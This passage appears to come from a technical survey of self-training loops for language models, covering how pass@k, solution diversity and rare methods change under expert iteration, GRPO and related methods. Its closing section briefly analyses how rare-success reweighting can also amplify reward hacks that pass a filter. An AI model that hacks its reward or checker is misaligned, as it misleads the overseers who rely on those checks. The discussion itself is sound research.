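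The third-round increase in pass@1, from 43.3% to 44.1%, is weak evidence of further progress. The researchers tried four thresholds for how strongly the model's repeated judgments had to agree in that round. Only one improved on the second round, and the other three gave between 40.4% and 42.6%. The safest reading is that progress had stopped after two rounds.

Lost variety doesn't seem to explain why the model stopped improving. When the researchers replaced its judgments with the true answers in the third round, accuracy reached 52.6%, so the model was still producing correct solutions that a better filter could use. Its judgment was poor at first, when it accepted 26 of 50 correct solutions and 21 of 50 wrong ones, giving correct solutions a w of only 1.2. After one round, it accepted 31 correct and 9 wrong solutions, for a w of 3.4. So, at least on this small sample, its filter improved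 while its gains shrank.

### When accuracy itself turns down

Pass@1 rose in the examples so far, but it can fall in longer runs. Zhong and colleagues extended their medical-exam experiment on Qwen2.5-1.5B to five rounds, and accuracy rose and then declined with both STaR and ReST-EM. Over the first three rounds, STaR went from 36.0% to 37.8% and 38.5%, and ReST-EM from 41.6% to 42.8% and 45.5%. The model had scored 38.1% before any self-training, so STaR had gained only 0.4 points by the third round. On a model twice the size, STaR was already falling by the third round, from 50.8% to 47.8%.

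Zhong and colleagues suspect overfitting to easy problems, which supply most of the kept attempts. Even Qwen2.5-7B failed all ten attempts on more than 500 of the training questions, so those questions supplied no kept attempts. Zhong and colleagues' method, which recovers some correct answers from failed attempts and removes repetitive solutions, kept improving for all five rounds, though by less each time.

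They also found that a model can keep losing accuracy on other tasks after it has nearly stopped improving on the one it is trained on. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on GSM8K for three rounds with an iterative form of DPO that pairs correct solutions with wrong ones. Accuracy on GSM8K was 91.4% after the first round and 91.9% after the third. Over the same rounds, accuracy on the medical exam, which wasn't part of the training, fell from 52.6% to 48.4% and then 41.3%, a drop that testing only on GSM8K would have missed. The exam is multiple-choice and GSM8K isn't, so part of the drop may come from the difference in answer format.

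### Why moderate difficulty works best

*A Task-Centric Theory for Iterative Self-Improvement with Easy-to-Hard Curricula* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) explains why some runs improve for several rounds and others don't. The theory treats each round as a full refit to a limited number of correct attempts. If the model tries n problems once each and its accuracy is x, about nx attempts pass the filter. Keeping more attempts makes the refit more reliable, which raises accuracy, so more attempts pass in the next round.

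Leaving out some small corrections, they prove that the next round's accuracy is, with high probability, at least

1 − a/√x

where a shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. It also depends on how unevenly the model's successes are spread over the problems.

When a = 0.3, a model that starts at 20% accuracy is guaranteed to reach at least 33% after one round, 48% after two and 57% after three, and the guarantee levels off at 62%. For a model that starts below about 11%, the guarantee is lower than its current accuracy and falls with each round. Using four times as many problems lowers a to 0.15 and widens the range of starting accuracies for which the guarantee improves from 11–62% to 2–84%. The guarantees are lower limits, so a model outside the range may still improve.

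Liu and colleagues ran three rounds on six models, using GSM8K and the easy part of a DeepMind set of school mathematics problems. The table shows pass@1 before and after the three rounds.

| Model | GSM8K | DeepMind problems |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 3.0% → 2.7% | 18.9% → 36.1% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 6.1% → 5.6% | 37.0% → 54.4% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 10.4% → 13.6% | 55.9% → 70.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 18.1% → 20.2% | 74.0% → 83.0% |
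| Qwen3-8B | 27.5% → 30.7% | 85.1% → 92.8% |
| Qwen3-32B | 38.6% → 43.8% | 97.9% → 96.7% |

The three declines occur at starting accuracies of 3%, 6% and 98%, in line with the theory. But starting accuracy depends on the whole setup, not just the problems. Qwen2.5-7B starts at 18% on GSM8K here, but it started at 84% in Zhong and colleagues' work, after they had trained it on about a thousand worked examples.

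Using more problems per round improved results, as the theory predicts. With 600 problems per round, Qwen3-8B's score on GSM8K fell from 27.5% to 21.6% in the first round and recovered only to 23.5% by the end. With 2,400, it rose to 30.7%. Allowing up to 16 attempts per problem and keeping the first correct one brought it to 32.9%.

All these figures are for pass@1, but another of their experiments shows a loss of coverage directly. In that experiment, Llama-3.2-1B had to give the length of the shortest path between two points in a network. On the harder versions, some runs ended with a model that never got a certain path length right, although it still got others right. Average accuracy can hide such a loss, as it hides the second problem in the example at the start of this section.

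### Loops that solve more problems each round

The best-known case of growing coverage is formal theorem proving, where a proof checker verifies every step, so the filter accepts hardly any wrong attempts. In *Formal Mathematics Statement Curriculum Learning*, Polu and colleagues (2022) alternated proof search with training on the proofs found. Over repeated rounds, the model solved harder and harder statements. It solved far more than proof search without retraining did with the same amount of compute.

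That comparison is essential because a running total of solved problems can't go down, and even a model that never changes will add to it with each new batch of attempts. The total also doesn't show whether the latest model could solve the earlier problems again. In the two-problem example, both problems would still count as solved however rarely the model now solved the second one. Pass@k can therefore fall while the total grows, and a loop that stores its old solutions can benefit from them in later training.

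STaR keeps at most one attempt per problem, so the number of problems solved in each round can be estimated from the size of its training set. Averaged over three models and two tasks, the training sets of Zhong and colleagues held 5,700, 6,100 and 6,400 examples in successive rounds. About 1,000 of these were seed examples, so the number of solved problems grew from roughly 4,700 to 5,400. With a single attempt per problem, however, this count measures only pass@1 on the training problems.

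Singh and colleagues measured pass@k for a large model trained with ReST-EM. Pass@k was higher after training than before at every k they tried, and the difference was usually largest at k = 1. So expert iteration doesn't inevitably lower pass@k at large k, at least over the few rounds they ran.

### The same question in policy-gradient training

Much of the debate about narrowing started with policy-gradient methods. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (Yue et al., 2025) compared models before and after reinforcement learning on checkable tasks. According to *What pass@k Cannot Measure* (Rath, Dandekar et al., 2026), the trained models had higher pass@k at small k, but the original models overtook them once k reached the tens or hundreds. This held for six algorithms and for several models with at least seven billion parameters.

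One possible explanation is that the trained models sample less randomly. Yue and colleagues tested this by raising the trained model's sampling temperature, which makes its choices more random, until its entropy matched the original model's. Entropy here measures how evenly a model spreads probability over possible next tokens. The difference in pass@k shrank but didn't disappear, so reduced randomness explains only part of it.

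Later studies disagree about the cause and the direction of the change. Rath and colleagues describe two from 2026. In the first, Nicolicioiu and colleagues found that a form of self-distillation, in which a model learns from its own sampled demonstrations, raised pass@1 but left pass@16 flat. In one setting, it produced higher token entropy than reinforcement learning but lower pass@16. In the second, Kim and colleagues found that GRPO increased token entropy and self-distillation reduced it in two models of seven to eight billion parameters that had already learned to reason from a stronger model's output. In the comparison described earlier, Chaudhry found only small differences in pass@64 between the original model, RFT and GRPO.

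### What pass@k leaves out

For a single problem, pass@k depends only on the probability that an attempt is correct, not on how many methods the correct attempts use. Suppose one model solves a problem by five methods, each on 10% of attempts, and another solves it by one method on 50%. Both have a pass@8 of 99.6%, and they are equal at every other k. The first model could lose four of its methods over several rounds without any change in pass@k if the fifth rose to 50% of attempts.

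Even averaged over problems, pass@k isn't a reliable measure of whether a model has lost methods. It can fall without the model losing any, as Plyusov and colleagues showed with mazes. It can also stay stable when the model has lost methods that these problems didn't require, so detecting that loss takes different problems.

On tasks with few possible answers, guessing can also raise pass@k. Someone who picks at random among four options has a 99% chance of being right at least once in 16 attempts. Sun and colleagues left a question-answering benchmark out of their pass@k test because the scores were close to 1 at large k.

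Rath and colleagues showed in October 2026 that this blind spot matters in practice. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on 1,500 GSM8K problems that it solved on some but not all of eight attempts. One version used GRPO, and another used a form of RFT that kept only the shortest correct attempt at each problem. They trained each version for one pass over the problems, with three random seeds, and then drew 32 attempts at each of 100 new problems.

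| Measure | RFT | GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Change in token entropy | +0.028 | −0.055 |
| Change in distinct answers per problem | +0.56 | −1.30 |
| Change in entropy of final answers | +0.091 | −0.164 |
| pass@1 after training | 57.1% | 63.4% |
| pass@8 after training | 91.0% | 91.4% |
| pass@32 after training | 97.2% | 96.9% |

All three measures of diversity rose with RFT and fell with GRPO in every seed, but pass@8 and pass@32 were nearly the same for both methods. The experiment could have missed a difference of two or three points at these values of k, but there was no sign in the pass@k results that the models had changed in opposite ways.

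Part of the difference in diversity is an artifact. Each GSM8K problem has a single correct answer, so a model that is wrong more often will usually give more distinct answers. When the researchers compared equal numbers of wrong answers, GRPO's were only 2% to 3% less varied. The wording of correct solutions provides stronger evidence. The fraction of three-word sequences that were unique among a problem's correct solutions was 15% lower for GRPO than for RFT, and 14% lower when all solutions were cut to the same length. These figures come from two seeds and measure variety of wording, which isn't necessarily variety of method.

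More variety didn't make the RFT model better. Its pass@1 on GSM8K ended one to two points below the starting model's, while GRPO gained about five points. On 100 of the hardest MATH500 problems, RFT was 3 to 3.5 points below the starting model at one, two and four attempts. GRPO was also lower, by 0.7 points at one attempt and 3.7 at 16, but these differences could be due to chance. GRPO led RFT on the hard problems only because its scores fell less, which a comparison without the starting model would not have shown.

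Keeping the shortest correct attempt may account for some of RFT's results. Zhong and colleagues found that training on the shortest correct solutions lowered accuracy on the medical exam. Very short solutions may also be unusual for the model, and training on unusual outputs could raise its entropy. Sun and colleagues' filter did the reverse when it picked the most probable answer. Neither experiment shows how keeping every correct attempt affects variety.

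Rath and colleagues describe a metric called UCC@k, proposed by Lee and colleagues, that does measure variety. It groups a model's correct solutions by meaning, calculates the chance that k attempts include at least one solution from each group, and adds up those chances. In the example above, if every method forms its own group, the model with five methods scores 2.8 at k = 8 and the model with one method scores 1.0. The score depends on how well the grouping separates differences in method from differences in phrasing.

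### Why the studies disagree

The studies differ in so many ways that most of their results don't directly contradict one another.

| Study | Training | Model size | Rounds | pass@1 | Larger k |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sun and colleagues | imitation of self-chosen answers | 3–4 billion | about 10 | mostly up | slightly down |
| Qi and colleagues | DPO on self-judged pairs | 4 billion | 3 | up | flat |
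| Zhong and colleagues | imitation of correct attempts | 1.5 billion | 5 | up, then down | not measured |
| Liu and colleagues | imitation of correct attempts | 1–32 billion | 3 | up at moderate difficulty | not measured |
| Rath and colleagues, RFT | imitation of the shortest correct attempt | 1.5 billion | 1 | down | down on hard problems at k = 2 and 4 |
| Rath and colleagues, GRPO | policy gradient | 1.5 billion | 187 steps | up on easier problems | no clear change on hard problems |
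| Yue and colleagues | policy gradient | 7 billion or more | many steps | up | down in the tens to hundreds |

Differences in training method probably explain much of the disagreement. In Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar's theory, DPO evens out the probabilities of correct attempts, which could help explain why pass@32 held steady for Qi and colleagues. Small policy-gradient steps can favor whichever correct method is already common, and the self-chosen answers of Sun and colleagues favor it even more directly. A plain correctness check with full refits doesn't favor one equally good method over another. It reduces variety mainly when one method works on more problems than another, or when samples are small.

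The effect of model size is harder to separate from the other factors. The clearest falls at large k come from models with at least seven billion parameters, while Rath and colleagues' results come from a model with 1.5 billion. But Yue and colleagues also tested far larger values of k. In the two-problem example, the trained model falls behind at five attempts. If the second problem had started at 1% instead of 5%, the trained model would not fall behind until eight attempts, and the difference would keep growing well past 64. A study that stops at 8 or 32 attempts can therefore miss a loss that appears at 256.

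On easy benchmarks, pass@k is so close to 100% that models can differ only slightly. On very hard ones, the filter keeps few attempts, and training can lower accuracy at every k. On the hard problems of Rath and colleagues, the RFT model was already behind at a single attempt. That looks more like a general decline than the crossing curves of Yue and colleagues, where the trained models were ahead at small k.

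The number of rounds may be the most important factor in expert iteration, but it has the least evidence. In the example with methods A and B, pass@64 falls by less than three points in one round and by almost six in the next. The five-round runs of Zhong and colleagues improved at first and then declined, and their DPO run dropped more on the medical exam in the third round than in the second. Experiments that stop after one to three rounds could therefore miss much of the narrowing. A direct test would run expert iteration with a correctness filter for ten or more rounds and, after each round, measure pass@k for k up to several hundred and each method's share of the correct solutions.

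## Whether narrowing stops a rare behavior from spreading

According to the odds rule, repeated rounds can turn a one-in-a-thousand behavior into the usual one. Yet in several of the pass@k experiments, training made rare solutions rarer. Both can happen in the same run, because as one behavior's share grows, the combined share of the others shrinks. Whether a falling pass@k is evidence against the selection model depends on which problems the rare behavior helps with.

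### A rare method that is better on most problems

Suppose a model solves any problem 30% of the time with its usual method. A second method, which it uses once in a thousand attempts, works 90% of the time on 95% of the problems and never on the rest. Averaged over all problems, the second method passes 85.5% of the time, so w, the ratio of the two pass rates, is 2.85. If the model can't tell the two kinds of problem apart, full refits give these results.

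| Rounds | Share using the rare method | pass@1 | pass@64 | Chance that two attempts use different methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 30% | 100% | 0.2% |
| 5 | 16% | 39% | 100% | 27% |
| 7 | 60% | 64% | 100% | 48% |
| 10 | 97% | 84% | 97% | 5% |
| 12 | 99.7% | 85% | 95% | 0.7% |

Pass@64 stays at 100% until the rare method has taken over. It falls only afterward, as the model stops using the old method on the 5% of problems that need it. This fall results from the spread, so it can't have prevented the spread. Variety rises at first, because a model that nearly always used one method now uses two, and after seven rounds it is higher than at the start.

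If a method with a higher pass rate than its rivals lost share over several large rounds, that would be evidence against the selection model. Pass@k can't measure such a loss.

### A method that helps only on hard problems

Now suppose there are 900 easy problems and 100 hard ones. On the easy problems, every attempt has a 90% chance of passing, whatever method it uses. On the hard ones, an attempt passes only if it shows the rare behavior, and then it always passes. The model makes eight attempts at each problem and shows the behavior in one attempt in a thousand. Here the behavior's spread would raise pass@k on the hard problems, so a fall in pass@k on those problems would mean the behavior was disappearing.

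If the filter keeps every pass, it keeps about 6,480 attempts from the easy problems, of which 6.5 show the behavior, and on average only 0.8 of an attempt from the hard problems. Overall, attempts that show the behavior pass 91% of the time and other attempts pass 81% of the time, so w is only about 1.12, even though a tenth of the problems can't be solved without the behavior.

Keeping one random passing attempt per problem means that the easy problems supply 900 attempts, of which an average of 0.9 show the behavior, while the hard problems still add about 0.8. This raises w to about 1.89. The table also gives the chance that the behavior survives sampling luck, based on the earlier branching calculation.

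| Attempts kept per problem | w at the start | Examples of the behavior kept in the first round | Chance that it survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| one | 1.89 | 1.7 | 73% |
| up to two | 1.44 | 2.6 | 76% |
| up to four | 1.22 | 4.4 | 78% |
| every pass | 1.12 | 7.3 | 79% |

When the filter keeps at most one passing attempt per problem, the behavior reaches a majority in 15 rounds, compared with 60 when it keeps every pass. After six rounds, pass@64 over all 1,000 problems has risen from 90.6% to 99.3% with the cap, but only to 91.2% without it. Pass@1 has hardly moved in either case, because a behavior that appears in only 4% of attempts rarely affects a single try.

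But the cap slightly lowers the behavior's chance of survival. It raises w by discarding attempts at easy problems, including most of the examples of the rare behavior among them. More attempts at the hard problems would raise both w and the chance of survival, since each attempt is another chance for a success that only the rare behavior can produce.

These figures assume that the model uses the behavior equally often on all problems. If it can recognize the hard ones, examples from easy problems no longer dilute those from hard problems. Every kept attempt at a hard problem shows the behavior, so a single round could make it the model's usual approach to hard problems, provided that the model applies what it learns from one to the others. There would still be a 45% chance that none of the 800 attempts at hard problems shows the behavior.

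### A habit with no advantage

A behavior that passes as often as everything else keeps the same expected share in every round, so one that starts at one in a thousand attempts reaches 10% in at most one run in a hundred. It is much more likely to disappear. With eight copies in a training set of 8,000 and exact refits, the behavior is gone within ten rounds in 25% of runs and within 20 rounds in 48%.

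Nothing in the usual training objective prevents this loss. Lochab, Li and Zhang (2026) prove in *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* that the objective does not favor any correct answer over another. The objective is the total probability of a correct answer, so a model reaches the maximum of 1 whether it always gives the same correct answer or spreads its probability evenly over all correct answers.

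They also ran GRPO on a softmax with 20 possible outputs, three of them correct. When the starting probabilities of the three were in the ratio 4:2:1, all five runs concentrated on the most common one. When the three started equal, each run still concentrated on one of them, which was the same output in three runs and a different one in each of the other two. This is the same rich-get-richer effect, which gives a rare correct answer less chance than neutral drift would.

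So the selection model easily explains why a model loses rare solutions that were no better than its common ones. The loss of solutions that a model needed is harder to explain.

### The race against lost variety

Other changes may remove a useful behavior before it has time to spread. At w = 2, a behavior that starts at one in a thousand needs ten rounds to reach a majority. Drift can halve the variety within a problem in under three rounds if the model learns each problem separately from four kept attempts, but drift hardly matters if the model learns one general preference from thousands of kept attempts.

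Even then, a strong competitor can crowd out the behavior after a few rounds. Suppose the behavior starts at 0.1% of attempts and passes half the time, a rival starts at 10% and passes 90% of the time, and all other attempts pass 20% of the time. The behavior is better than average at first, and its share rises to 0.21% in two rounds. By then the rival accounts for most attempts, so the behavior is worse than average. Its share is back below 0.1% by round four and down to 0.003% by round ten, when a batch of 8,000 attempts would usually contain no example of it. If some hard problems can be solved only with this behavior, the model can in practice no longer solve them.

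Song, Kempe and Munos (2025), in *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning*, compared reinforcement learning on mathematics with repeated sampling from the starting model. They used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen-2.5-7B-Base, with sets of 7,500 and 3,840 training questions. After each pass through the questions, they counted how many each method had solved at least once so far, given the same number of attempts. Reinforcement learning had solved more questions at first, but eventually it had solved fewer than sampling from the starting model.

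Song and colleagues found that the trained model gave fewer distinct answers to questions it hadn't yet solved. A question with no correct attempts gives the model no reward to learn from, so this loss of variety must have come from training on the questions it had solved. Fewer distinct answers meant a lower chance of a first success. Because the same weights are used for every question, training on some questions can remove a useful behavior on others before it produces a correct answer for the filter to keep.

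*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (June 2026) tracked gains and losses separately. Chen, Zheng and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B for 20 passes over about 7,500 competition problems and tested it on 976 others, with 256 attempts at each. The starting model had failed every attempt on 265 of the test problems. The trained model solved 70 of these at least once after two passes, but only 38 after 20. By then it could also no longer solve 152 of the 711 problems that the starting model could. They interpret this as training helping the model solve new problems early on, with later sharpening masking the gain.

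The losses are better established than the gains. Only three of the 70 newly solved problems had five or more correct attempts out of 256, and 43 had just one. A second batch from the untrained model would also have solved some problems that the first batch missed. By contrast, 32 of the 152 lost problems had at least five correct attempts before training, and bad luck in the second sample would rarely reduce that to zero. But luck alone wouldn't make the number of newly solved problems fall from 70 to 38, so later training probably undid some of the gains.

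Chen, Zheng and colleagues call the later phase overtraining. With eight attempts per problem, a single success suggests a success rate of around one in eight, and at that rate pass@256 is already practically 1. Further updates on the problem can raise pass@1 but can barely raise pass@256. Yet those problems received most of the updates. The fraction of problems with seven or eight correct attempts out of eight grew from 16% to 64% during training. Between the fifth and twentieth passes, average pass@1 on two harder benchmarks rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

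Stopping early keeps more of the model's original variety. In a related training method that gives successes less weight than failures, pass@256 on one benchmark fell from 80.9% before training to 79.4% after five passes and 77.9% after 20. But stopping early may not give a useful one-in-a-thousand behavior enough time to spread.

### What happens when training favors rare successes

A solution may be missing from samples because the model could never find it or because other solutions displaced it. An experiment can help separate these explanations by changing only how much weight training gives to rare successes, while keeping the model, problems and checker fixed. If pass@k then recovers, the model was able to find those solutions, and ordinary training had let others displace them. Li and Liu call an increase in rare but reachable behavior "tail reweighting" and warn that people can easily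 mistake it for a new capability.

In *Rewarding the Unlikely*, He, Fried and Welleck (2025) used GRPO to train a formal theorem prover on about 9,600 theorems, with 32 attempts at each and a proof checker to decide which attempts succeeded. The trained prover's pass@k was higher than the starting model's up to about k = 16, but lower at the largest values of k, which went up to 512.

Pass@512 depends mainly on problems that the model solves about once in 512 attempts. Raising the success rate on such a problem by a fifth raises the chance of solving it in 512 attempts from 63% to 70%. So He and colleagues took the correct proofs from the first 800 problems, ranked each group by how probable the proofs were under the starting model, and checked which had become more probable after training. The most probable proofs in a group often had, but the least probable almost never had, a pattern they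 call rank bias.

The remedy reduces the reward for a correct proof by up to a quarter, with the largest reduction for the most probable proof in the group. Wrong proofs still get zero reward. With this change and two optimization steps per batch, the pattern reversed, and rare correct proofs became the most likely to gain probability. Pass@k rose substantially at large k and fell slightly at k = 1 and 2. The table shows how many of the 9,600 training theorems each version solved in a single pass.

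| Training | Theorems solved |
|---|---|
| None, sampling only | 7,707 |
| Ordinary GRPO | 7,860 |
| GRPO with two steps per batch | 8,008 |
| GRPO favoring unlikely proofs | 8,023 |
| GRPO favoring unlikely proofs, two steps per batch | 8,065 |

The last three versions also had a stronger penalty for moving away from the starting model. In a control run, the stronger penalty alone prevented pass@k from falling at large k but did little to raise it. The penalty therefore preserved rare solutions without making them common.

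Taking extra steps per batch helps, which fits the earlier account of refits that stop too soon. GRPO limits how far one batch can raise the probability of any attempt. Once the probable proofs reach that limit, they stop contributing, and the remaining steps act on the rarer ones. However, the ranking compares whole proofs, so a familiar argument in unusual wording counts as rare, which makes the ranking less reliable as evidence about methods.

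The remedy of Lochab and colleagues similarly shifts weight from more probable correct attempts to less probable ones, while keeping the total weight of the correct attempts in a group unchanged. Across five mathematics benchmarks, average pass@64 was 3.5 to 4.8 points higher than with GRPO for three models. Average pass@1 was about the same for two of them and two points lower for the smallest. The equations in correct solutions were also more varied. These results show that ordinary training does worse than it could at large k. They don't show that the remedy restores everything the starting models could do, because the comparison is with GRPO and not with those models.

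*Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning*, a September 2026 paper by Ramasubramanian, Arora and colleagues, replaces the usual training objective, average reward, with the logarithm of the probability that the reward exceeds a randomly chosen threshold. If that probability is p, taking the logarithm multiplies the usual update by 1/p, so rare high rewards get much more weight.

Suppose rewards are pass-or-fail and the only way to succeed is a behavior that appears in one in a thousand attempts. In the softmax model with η = 0.1, ordinary updates take about 5,100 steps to make this behavior a majority, because its growth rate is proportional to its share of attempts, p. Dividing the updates by p cancels that factor and reduces the time to about 40 steps. In practice the gain is smaller, because a group of 16 attempts can increase an update's weight by a factor of only about 16 and usually contains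 no success.

The new method is closely related to the per-problem cap. With pass-or-fail rewards, it divides one unit of credit among all the successful attempts at a problem, which on average gives the same result as keeping one random success per problem. A simple change to the filter in expert iteration can therefore do much of what this objective does for a policy gradient.

Ramasubramanian and colleagues tested the new method on a task where a safe choice competes with rare better ones. Qwen3-1.7B had to rewrite slow C++ programs to run faster. The reward was zero for a wrong program and equal to the speedup for a correct one. At the start, 74.4% of attempts were wrong, 23.5% were correct but no faster, and 2.1% were correct and faster. With GRPO and another standard method, the model soon learned to copy its input. More than 98% of its programs were then correct, with an average reward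 just under 1. With the new method, the model took more risks and got more programs wrong, but its average reward reached 2.92. Its best of 1,024 attempts ran 7.7 times as fast as the input on average, while the copying models never beat the input.

This is some of the clearest evidence that common behavior can displace rare behavior the model already produces. From the beginning, about 20 in every thousand of the model's own samples were faster programs. Copying displaced them because it was common and reliable early on, when most attempts to improve a program broke it, even though copying wasn't the best policy for the objective that GRPO was maximizing.

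They also trained models to find shortest paths through mazes, starting from success rates between 0.01% and 1%. At the lowest rates, the new method learned reliably but the standard methods didn't. Partial credit for getting closer to the goal must have helped, since at a success rate of 0.01%, a group of 16 attempts would contain a shortest path less than 0.2% of the time.

### When the successes come from outside

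Enriched sampling addresses the same problem by making successes more frequent before the update, for example by giving the model hints. In *Understanding Enrichment in Reinforcement Learning* (October 2026), Kim and Barke trained Qwen3-1.7B on 500 math problems that it solved in about 2% of attempts. In some runs, another copy of the model made attempts after seeing part of a solution as a hint, and the main model learned from those attempts without seeing the hint.

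Training without hints led on pass@1 until about halfway through the 500 updates, but finished behind. Its final pass@k was below the starting model's, while pass@k rose in both versions with hints. Kim and Barke attribute this to the small number of early successes, which were concentrated on a few problems. Training without hints reinforced that narrow set.

Their experiment is weaker evidence that the missing solutions had been outcompeted. They say the hints supplied successes that the model wouldn't have generated, so the model may have learned something new from them. One of their two versions corrects for how much likelier the hint made each attempt, which in theory gives the same average update as ordinary training. Pass@k rose in that version too, which might suggest that ordinary training missed these solutions mainly by chance in sampling. But they used GRPO, for which the theory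 doesn't fully hold.

Enrichment can also favor the wrong solutions. In one example, the model finds a correct answer A 1% of the time and an equally good answer B 4% of the time. Hints change these rates to 10% and 2%. Without a correction, each A counts as if its reward were 10 and each B as if its reward were 0.5. In a simulation, hints made solutions worth half the full reward more common and solutions worth the full reward less common. Training with those hints settled at half the full reward, while training without them eventually reached the better solutions.

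In a different intervention, Chen, Zheng and colleagues trained only on problems where all eight attempts had failed, lowering the probability of those attempts. This raised pass@256 above the starting model's on two harder benchmarks without rewarding any success. Training only on problems with more successes lowered pass@256, and the losses were greater where success was more common.

Since these updates contained no correct attempts to imitate, the improvement must have come from lowering the probability of wrong attempts, which shifted some probability to correct solutions that the model already had a small chance of producing. This supports the idea that the solutions were available, but it also shows that an intervention can help rare solutions without selecting for them. Plain expert iteration can't make this kind of update because it discards failed attempts. The results come from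 single runs of one model.

### An older loop that narrowed too early

The problem predates language models. The cross-entropy method, an optimization technique from the late 1990s, draws many candidates from a probability distribution, keeps the best, fits the distribution to those, and repeats. *Low-complexity modular policies*, a paper on playing Pac-Man, describes the method as random guessing made highly effective by a trick.

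Szita and Lőrincz used the method in 2006 to find good settings for a program that plays Tetris. The distribution narrowed too soon, and the search got stuck on mediocre settings. They fixed this by adding noise to widen the distribution after each refit. According to the survey *The Game of Tetris in Machine Learning* (2019), their player cleared 350,000 lines.

A simplified version shows why running longer didn't help. Suppose candidates follow a normal distribution along one scale, higher is always better, and each round keeps the top 10% and refits the distribution to them. The first round moves the average up by about 1.75 standard deviations and shrinks the standard deviation to 41% of what it was. Each later move is 41% as long as the one before. The average can therefore never get more than about three of the original standard deviations from its starting point, even if the best settings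 are ten away. Adding a fixed amount of noise after every refit keeps the spread from shrinking to zero, so the search keeps moving.

After several rounds, a language model can usually still produce a rare method, however unlikely, whereas the Tetris search had to reach settings that its first distribution would almost never produce. But in both loops, fitting closely to the few samples that pass a strict filter removes the variety that the next round needs.

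Noise doesn't favor good candidates over bad ones, so the filter has to sort them. This does little harm in Tetris but can do a lot in a language model, where most random changes to a solution make it wrong. Lochab and colleagues tested a comparable method, a bonus for spreading probability over all outputs. For Qwen2.5-7B, it raised average pass@64 from 68.4% to 69.0%, while shifting weight among correct attempts raised it to 73.2%.

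### Protecting rare solutions that nobody wants

Methods that protect rare successes protect whatever the filter accepts, including shortcuts. Suppose the filter accepts nine honest solutions to a problem and one hack. Lochab and colleagues' objective is highest when the model produces all ten equally often, so the hack would make up 10% of attempts, however rare it was at first. Under ordinary training, a hack that started at one in a thousand attempts and passed the filter no more often than honest work would probably disappear.

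Each update pushes only moderately toward rare attempts. Suppose a group contains three equally probable honest solutions and a hack one hundredth as probable. At the setting Lochab and colleagues used, the hack gets about twice the weight of each honest solution. But it gets extra weight every time it appears and passes, until it is about as probable as each honest solution. The remedy of He and colleagues would also reward a rare hack slightly more than a common honest proof, though their proof checker allowed few opportunities for hacks.

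When rewards have no fixed scale for success, a faulty measurement can also make a bad attempt look exceptional. Ramasubramanian and colleagues measured the speed of programs in a simulator so that random variation in timing wouldn't be mistaken for improvement. With an ordinary clock, a method that gives the most weight to the rarest high rewards would have given much of that weight to programs that were measured as fast by chance.
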